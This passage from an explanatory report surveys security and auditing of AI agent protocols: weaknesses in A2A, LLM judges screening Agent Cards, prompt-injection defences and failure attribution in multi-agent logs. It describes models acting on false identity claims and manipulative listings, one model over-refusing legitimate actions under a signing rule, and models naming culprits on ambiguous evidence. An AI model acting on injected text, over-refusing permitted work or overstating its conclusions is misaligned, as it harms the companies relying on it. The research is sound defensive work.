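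The models responded much less dependably to evidence of identity. In another test, describing the sender's identity as verified made no difference to Claude, which never acted on the false claims, or to Llama, which acted on 98.3% of them. Nemotron went from acting on 50% of the false claims to acting on none, but it also became far less likely to act on true ones.

### Three guarantees that A2A lacks

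Formal protocols can fail too, if their rules omit a check that everyone assumes is there. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, looked for such omissions in version 1.0 of A2A, whose specification describes most of the required behaviour in prose:

1. A model extracted 929 statements from the specification, and a further step checked each one against the original text.
2. Software kept the 283 statements that describe a state of the exchange or a move between states. From these, the researchers' tools built a finite-state machine, a map of every situation the agents can be in and every permitted move. It had 37 states and 76 transitions.
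3. A model searched the map for moves that lacked a safeguard. Another step then tried to refute each suspected weakness by finding a rule that already prevented it.
4. Three of the researchers reviewed the weaknesses that survived.

The search produced 17 candidate vulnerabilities. The refutation step removed one, and the reviewers removed a duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented. A party could exploit each of the remaining eleven while following every rule and recommendation in the specification and turning on every optional protection, including signed Agent Cards. Better programming at each company therefore wouldn't be enough to fix them, and the protocol itself has to change.

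The formal map seems to have been essential. Given the specification alone, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine weaknesses in two attempts, and existing rules or other checks ruled out all nine. This supports the case for formal protocols, since a strong model reading prose rules couldn't reliably tell what they permitted. The eleven confirmed weaknesses are a minimum, because the method can't show that it found them all.

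One of the eleven problems involves who owns a conversation. A2A gives related tasks a shared conversation identifier so that the seller's agent can remember what the buyer said before. The specification assigns each task to the client that created it, but doesn't assign the conversation to anyone. One customer could therefore receive answers that draw on another customer's history, or add misleading material to that history. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record who started each conversation and refuse access to anyone else unless the owner has agreed to share it.

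A2A also doesn't preserve identity when agents delegate. Each agent can identify only the agent that contacted it directly. For example, the conference company's agent might order from the furniture maker's agent, which hires a carrier's agent, which then requests permission to charge a customs account. The request passes back up the chain, and the conference company can see only that the furniture maker's agent sent it, not which agent needs the permission or why. The proposed fix is a signed token that travels with the task and lists the original client and every agent in the chain. Credentials the company issues would work only for the agent named in them, so an agent in the middle couldn't use them itself.

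Agent Cards leave another gap, because publishers can list whatever skills they like. An agent that has never handled medical records can advertise that skill, receive confidential records and return invented results without breaking a rule. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that an independent body sign a statement linking the skill to a particular agent for a limited period. Clients would have to check this statement before handing over sensitive work, and would accept it only from bodies they had already chosen to trust. The statement would give the client someone besides the agent's publisher to hold responsible, though it wouldn't guarantee good work.

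The researchers described each of the three problems in Alloy or TLA+, formal languages that let software search for ways to violate a guarantee. The software found a violation of each guarantee under A2A's existing rules, and each guarantee held once they added the proposed repair. They didn't check repairs for the other eight weaknesses, and they leave open whether the changes would work with existing A2A software. They told A2A's maintainers about the conversation and delegation problems, and the maintainers are working with them on the specification.

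A published protocol has an advantage because anyone can examine its rules, and one correction can protect every company that adopts the new version. If two agents rely on an unwritten understanding about who may join a conversation, researchers have no text to analyse. But the repair for advertised skills shows the limit of a published protocol, because someone still has to interpret and vouch for a phrase like "experienced in bulk furniture orders".

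### Judging the text of 310 Agent Cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also examined the text of real companies' Agent Cards. Two people independently read all 310 cards and labelled each benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and settled the other ten by discussion. They classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and 1 as malicious. The malicious card was the one containing the request for the top recommendation. They judged only the text, so an agent with a benign card might still behave badly.

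The researchers then asked nine LLMs to judge the same cards. The models had no tools and no memory, so that a card which fooled the judge couldn't make it do anything. Counting suspicious and malicious cards together as untrusted, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate overall:

| | GPT-5.5 raised an alarm | GPT-5.5 raised no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted cards | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Benign cards | 14 | 268 | 282 |
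| All cards | 39 | 271 | 310 |

The judge caught 25 of the 28 untrusted cards (89%). It also flagged about 5% of the benign cards, and because there were ten times as many of those, only 25 of the 39 cards it flagged (64%) were untrusted. Its overall accuracy was 94.5%, but a judge that never flagged anything would have scored about 91% on these cards.

False alarms matter more as untrusted cards become rarer. If only 1% of cards were untrusted and the judge kept the same error rates, it would correctly flag about 89 cards in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 490, so only 15% of its alarms would be right. If a buyer automatically rejected flagged cards, most of the suppliers it turned away would be honest.

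Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed five of the 28 untrusted cards but wrongly flagged only two benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign cards. In a larger test, the researchers applied each of ten kinds of manipulation to 60 benign cards. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and flagged one of the 60 originals. On a separate set of 260 artificial cards, the share caught ranged from 92.3% for GPT-5.5 down to 25.8% for the weakest model, so a company's protection depends heavily on which model it uses as the judge.

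### MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP compared

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP, A2A and Agora with the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). ANP gives each agent a decentralized identifier, an identity that its owner can prove with a cryptographic key without relying on a central registry. The researchers considered twelve weaknesses across a protocol's life, from registering an agent to updating it. They scored each weakness from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for impact, multiplied the two scores, and counted a result of 6 or 9 as high risk.

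| Protocol | How one party identifies another | Risk when setting up | Risk in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Mainly by a server's or tool's name and description | Higher | High |
| A2A | By a login; Agent Cards describe their own agents | In between | Moderate |
| Agora | Agents declare their own identities; proof is optional | Higher | High |
| ANP | By a cryptographic identifier | Lower | Mixed |

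MCP and Agora also had high risks when agents or their software changed, while ANP again did somewhat better. MCP and Agora both have weak proof of identity. The ranking doesn't follow how much prose each protocol uses, since Agora relies on prose the most, but MCP's tool calls are highly structured and it fared just as badly.

The scores are the researchers' judgments from reading the specifications, because there were too few public deployments to count real incidents. Some scores seem too harsh. The comparison treats Agent Cards as unsigned, although A2A 1.0 allows signatures. It also describes Agora's protocol documents as easy to alter, although each document's hash would reveal a change. But the hash doesn't show who wrote the document, so an agent could still adopt a bad one. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that optional signing in another protocol,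 ACP, greatly reduces spoofing when companies turn it on.

Anbiaee and colleagues tested one of MCP's weaknesses by connecting a client to two servers that offered a payment tool with the same name, only one of which was the approved provider. When the client used the first tool on its list, it chose the wrong provider in all 100 trials or in none, depending only on the order of the list. When the tools had identical descriptions and the client broke the tie at random, it chose the wrong one in 52 of 100 trials. These results follow almost directly from the client's selection rules, and a more careful client could avoid the error. They still show that a correctly formatted request can go to the wrong company if the protocol doesn't tie a tool's name to its provider.

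### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Models can't reliably ignore instructions in the text they read, so many defences try to limit what that text can affect. Louck and colleagues reviewed twelve published defences, including AIRGuard, whose principle they quote: "untrusted resources may inform reasoning, but they must not authorize side effects". Under this principle, the seller's message could help the buyer's agent compare chairs but couldn't cause a payment.

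One way to resist prompt injection is to record where each piece of information came from. A defence called CaMeL labels values with their source, and another, PACT, sets different rules for different parts of an action. Under PACT, a web page may supply the body of an email but never the recipient. Similarly, the conference company could let a seller's message fill in the description on a purchase order but not the bank account to pay. These rules work well when the user has already decided the important details.

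They work less well when the user wants the agent to make a choice. If the conference company asks its agent to find a chair supplier, the supplier's name has to come from outside text. A strict rule would reject every supplier, and a looser one would let in the dishonest supplier along with the honest ones. Louck and colleagues make this argument about software packages, and it also applies to most of the shopping tasks agents are useful for. Some tasks even need outside text to determine the action, such as writing to Alice if a page is in English and to Bob if it isn't.

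Louck and colleagues' defence checks whether a publisher is entitled to make a claim. For example, a furniture maker may describe its own chairs but may not announce that a competitor has stopped making chairs. Software can check this without knowing whether the claim is true, because the catalogue records who owns each entry. However, it needs a model or other language tool to identify which product a sentence is about, and that step can fail.

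When the researchers used this check to decide which entries to alter, it stopped 130 of 131 successful manipulations and changed none of 348 honest choices. Applying it to every entry had a cost, which depended on how much text the software removed:

| What the software deleted | Honest choices that changed, first agent | Honest choices that changed, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the flagged sentence | 0.9% | 2.6% |
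| The publisher's whole description | 12.7% | 21.0% |

The second row roughly measures what buyers lose by ignoring all prose. Descriptions contain information that legitimately affects a choice, so an agent that reads only typed fields would sometimes choose differently for no good reason. On the thirteen additional agents, deleting the flagged sentences cut the success rate of false claims from 50.7% to 10.3%. The check can't stop a publisher from lying about its own product, and it doesn't cover text that tells the agent which criteria to use.

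A milder remedy, telling the model whose words it is reading, failed when Louck and colleagues tested it. They rewrote every description as a statement by its publisher, and the agent repeated the attribution but still chose the dishonest package all 72 times. Mao and colleagues had more success concealing the subagents' identities from the orchestrator, which helped most consistently of the three defences they tried. But the orchestrator then can't use accurate identity labels either, for example to give the hardest work to the strongest model.

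Requiring several signatures protects an important action even if one agent is compromised. Zhu and colleagues define the minimum number of signers an attacker would have to control as

κ = min |*Q*|, taken over every group *Q* of signers that can authorize the action.

If any one manager can approve the $20,000 chair purchase, κ is 1. If the company needs two of its three managers, κ is 2, so an attacker who has stolen one key can't produce a valid approval. This assumes the keys are truly separate and honest managers don't sign false claims. Two compromised managers could still approve a purchase that nobody needs, and the checking program would accept it. The rule may also make an agent too cautious. In one test, Claude went ahead with only 0.8% of legitimate actions under a two-of-three rule.

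For the chair order, the agents could sensibly use prose where mistakes are easy to correct. They could discuss colours, packaging and delivery times freely, while the warehouse address, price and bank account stay in signed, typed fields that no message can change by itself. If the conference company really moves to another warehouse in February, one of its employees would have to confirm the new address through a channel the two companies agreed on in advance, which takes a few minutes and would also stop the thief.

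## Which approach leaves a better record for auditors?

Suppose 400 of the chairs reach the warehouse on 1 March and the other 100 arrive on 9 March, after the conference has ended. The buyer wants compensation, the seller denies having promised arrival by the 1st, and the two companies give the agents' messages to an auditor. The auditor has to establish what the agents said, who sent each message and on whose authority, what the two sides agreed, and who broke the agreement. A typed log can settle more of these points without argument, but it leaves out anything the schema had no field for.

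### Two records of one late delivery

In the first hypothetical case, the agents wrote to each other in prose. In January the seller's agent wrote, "Confirmed, 500 chairs by 1 March." On 20 February it added, "Stock is a little tight, but we're doing all we can to have you ready."

If the agents used typed messages, including ones for delays and deliveries, the log would contain an order, a quote, an acceptance and two delivery reports, but no "delay" message.

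| The auditor must establish | From the prose transcript | From the typed log |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents said | Every word they exchanged | Every value they exchanged, and nothing outside the fields |
| Who sent each message | The account that logged in, if the companies recorded it | The same |
| Under whose authority | A sentence such as "Our manager has approved this" | A signed approval, if the schema requires one |
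| What they agreed | 500 chairs "by 1 March", meaning either arrival or dispatch | 500 chairs and a "deliver_by" date, as the schema defines it |
| Who broke the agreement | Depends on what "by" meant and whether the February message was a warning | The seller, if "deliver_by" means arrival |

The typed log is especially useful for showing that something didn't happen. An auditor can search it to confirm that no "delay" message was sent, whereas a reader of the transcript has to decide whether any sentence amounts to a warning. Software can also check the log against the protocol's rules and list every message that broke one, whether the log covers one order or 5,000. Doing this by reading is impractical, especially when agents exchange as many messages as OpenAI's did in the July 2026 incident.

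The transcript has the advantage of including the February message. If the schema allowed only a firm new date, the seller's agent had no way to report that stock was tight, and the typed log would make it look as if the seller had noticed nothing. A judge or a furniture salesman can also read a transcript without special software. It may even include an agent's reasons, though an auditor should treat these with care. An LLM writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and the reason it gives may have had little to do with its choice.

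Most auditors will have both free text and structured data in one log. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols and found that every agent-to-agent protocol among them mixes the two.

### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

The chair order has only a few messages between two agents, but a dozen agents inside the furniture maker might have handled it, and the auditor would want to know which one caused the delay. Researchers have been testing whether LLMs can work this out from logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer real-world questions.

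Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive error in each log. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if a log has several, the earliest counts. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. The best LLM methods of the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

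Two methods from October 2026 do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one, called EMFA, and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes the other. Neither method is given the correct answer to the question the agents were working on.

| Who&When results | Hand-built system (58 failures): agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated systems (126 failures): agent | Generated systems: step |
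|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

EMFA identified the correct agent in about 69% of the 184 failures, and BLADE identified the correct step in about 47%. This is accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but not to decide who should pay for a failure, since even EMFA would identify the wrong agent about three times in ten.

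Both methods begin by working out which earlier messages each step relied on. EMFA then traces the failure backwards, picks up to four suspects, and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have saved the task. BLADE checks whether each agent used its information properly. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. BLADE is meant to attribute the error to the agent that misread the result, not to the ones that repeated it.

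A typed log could record which message led to which, so no model would have to guess. But these links alone changed BLADE's step-level accuracy by only −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points across four sets of failures. Checking how agents used the information added another 2.4 to 3.4 points. An auditor therefore needs the contents of the messages as well as the links between them.

### Causing a failure and being responsible for it

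The answer also depends on what "responsible" means. Suppose the seller's planning agent wrote "first week of March", the carrier's agent chose the 9th, and the sales agent, whose job was to check the date against the order, didn't notice the error. Under the Who&When definition, the planning agent is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the delivery. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its dataset, TraceElephant. If a later agent had the task of catching an error and missed it, as the sales agent did here, that agent is responsible, because the system could have recovered until then.

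Neither definition determines who broke the agreement. The buyer's contract is with the furniture maker, which owes compensation for a late delivery whichever of its agents made the mistake. Failure attribution helps the maker repair its own system or recover money from its carrier. The buyer needs only the terms of the order and proof of when the chairs arrived.

### High scores on planted errors

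Some published scores are much higher than those on Who&When, but they come mostly from errors that researchers planted. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that these were made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This method firmly establishes the cause of each failure, which human labels can't do. BLADE found the right step 80.9% of the time on planted errors in a system called Magentic-One, but 31.0% of the time on the same system's natural failures, which make up the hand-built part of Who&When.

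*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that planted errors can leave clues that make them easy to find. In two other systems from *Who&When Pro*, a word-counting program that read each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% in one of these systems. In that system, the agent nearly always stopped writing out its reasoning after the planted error, so the error could be found by picking the last step with reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%. When they added ordinary reasoning after the error, these models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9.

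On a third dataset, a similar word-counting program caught 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 caught 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A company choosing a tool to audit its agents should therefore ask how well the tool catches natural errors.

### Logs that show the failure but not its cause

Companies often log which agent acted, when, and whether the step succeeded, but leave out the content to save space or protect confidential information. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured what a model could establish from such logs. They built 312 runs, 216 of which contained a fault. In each faulty run, an agent chose a valid code for the wrong record. A later step looked up the code and changed that record without any error, and only the final check revealed the problem. In the chair example, an agent would choose WAREHOUSE-2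 instead of WAREHOUSE-3, and a lorry would deliver the chairs on time to the wrong building.

Five recent models then examined different versions of each log. F1 is a score that falls with both missed failures and false alarms, and the ranges cover all five models:

| What the log contained | Detecting a failure (F1) | Finding the step where it began |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
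| The same steps with their content blacked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Fields compatible with OpenTelemetry, a common logging standard | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Only step types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

With the OpenTelemetry-compatible fields, 99% of the models' answers attributed the fault to the step where the wrong record changed, which would be like blaming the lorry driver in the chair example.

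The near-zero scores are largely due to the study's design. Zhu and Pu made the faulty runs in pairs that differed only in where the wrong choice arose, so the two runs in a pair looked almost the same in a log that left out the choices. They also included only a cautious selection of the fields that OpenTelemetry allows. But real failures gave a similar result. On 218 runs from TraceElephant, the five models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when they had the content and in none when they didn't.

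Prose transcripts can have the same gap. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably assign blame in at least 21% of those failures. In their own set of 220 failures, an LLM that could search the full record named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. A record's contents seem to matter at least as much as whether it uses a typed format.

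An incomplete log is more dangerous if the model reading it doesn't report that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu also prepared logs that fitted two different culprits equally well and told the models to say so when the evidence was insufficient. No model named a culprit when the logs were sparse. But when they were detailed and still ambiguous, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time. Asking the models to rule out the alternatives first lowered the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude, but made no difference for DeepSeek or Qwen. An auditor who uses a model should test it on some cases where the evidence doesn't identify a culprit before trusting its accusations.

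### A typed record for trading agents

Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, describe a system designed from the start to leave an auditable record. Its agents look for formulas that predict share prices. A report agent advises two "miners", one of which proposes formulas while the other proposes ways to measure them and build portfolios. Six evaluators judge the results, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times. Every message has three layers:

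| Layer | What it records |
|---|---|
| Envelope | The message's number and round, its sender and single receiver, the earlier state it follows from, its schema and who may see it |
| Body | The original content, which may be advice in prose |
| Provenance | The file and log it came from, whether it belongs to a trial, and whether the system kept the result |

To save time, the trials use another model to predict the advice that the miners would receive several cycles later. The miners try out this advice in a separate workspace, and the system keeps the results only if they pass four levels of checks. The evaluators must never see a prediction, because seeing it might lead them to agree with it. Software therefore rejects any prediction addressed to an evaluator, and an auditor can confirm from the log that each prediction went only to a miner.

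Li and colleagues compared this system with one in which the predicting model read the same information as free text. The typed records didn't improve the predictions, since the system kept 97.5% of the trials either way. The free-text version also found better formulas. On data that neither version had used, the median Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of each version's 100 most promising formulas was 0.86 with free text and 0.27 with typed records. Each version was run only once, so this difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to expect better results from typed records.

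The typed system rejected 33 of 1,341 trials, 6 because of evaluators' warnings and 27 because of poor performance. None of the 33 failed the checks on format and consistency, so those checks alone would not have caught work that the system was right to question.

Li and colleagues argue that the benefit is auditability, and that free text can't offer it because software has no recipient field to check. This is true only of text sent without an envelope. An A2A message, for example, goes to a known recipient whatever its text contains. Much of what makes the VST record auditable is in the envelope and the provenance layer, and companies could add both to messages written in ordinary English.

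The record also has limits that would matter in a dispute. "Replay" means reconstructing what happened from the saved messages. Running the agents again could give a different result, because LLMs don't always produce the same output. The system only adds entries to the log and never edits old ones, but Li and colleagues don't claim that an outsider could detect tampering. If the furniture maker kept such a log, the buyer would have to trust that nobody had altered it. The companies could reduce this problem by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one and sending each other the latest hash every day. Neither could then rewrite an old entry without the other noticing.

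All the agents worked for one firm and traded on one index of smaller Chinese companies, and the reported returns exclude trading costs. The researchers didn't try to break the safeguards, for example by sending a prediction to an evaluator. None of the studies here gave auditors a typed log and a transcript of the same events to see which led them to the right conclusion sooner, although that experiment would answer this section's question most directly.

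### What standards and law require

A2A gives both companies a task number and a series of task states to log, but it defines messages between agents, not an audit trail. Hiding each agent's workings from the other company protects trade secrets, as Lotfi and colleagues note, but the buyer then lacks much of the information that helped models find the cause of a failure in the experiments above. The buyer's auditor could see that the seller's agent marked the order "completed" but would need the seller's cooperation to learn why. The log also may not show whom an agent further down the chain was acting for, because identity doesn't carry over when agents delegate.

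OpenTelemetry gives companies a shared format for recording what their software does, and OpenInference extends it to LLM calls, retrieved documents and tool use. A company that adopts them can combine logs from many suppliers. It still has to choose what to record, and Zhu and Pu's results suggest that it should record the agents' choices and the information behind them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on ways to identify AI agents, which could help auditors connect an agent's actions to the person or company that authorized them. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies.

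Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Companies will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify whether the logs should be prose or typed records. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

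An agent that buys chairs would probably not count as high-risk, so the two companies would have to require record-keeping in their contract. Six months would be too short, because a buyer in the United States normally has four years to sue over a sale of goods under the Uniform Commercial Code. The contract could require both sides to keep the signed messages, the original text and each agent's inputs for at least four years.
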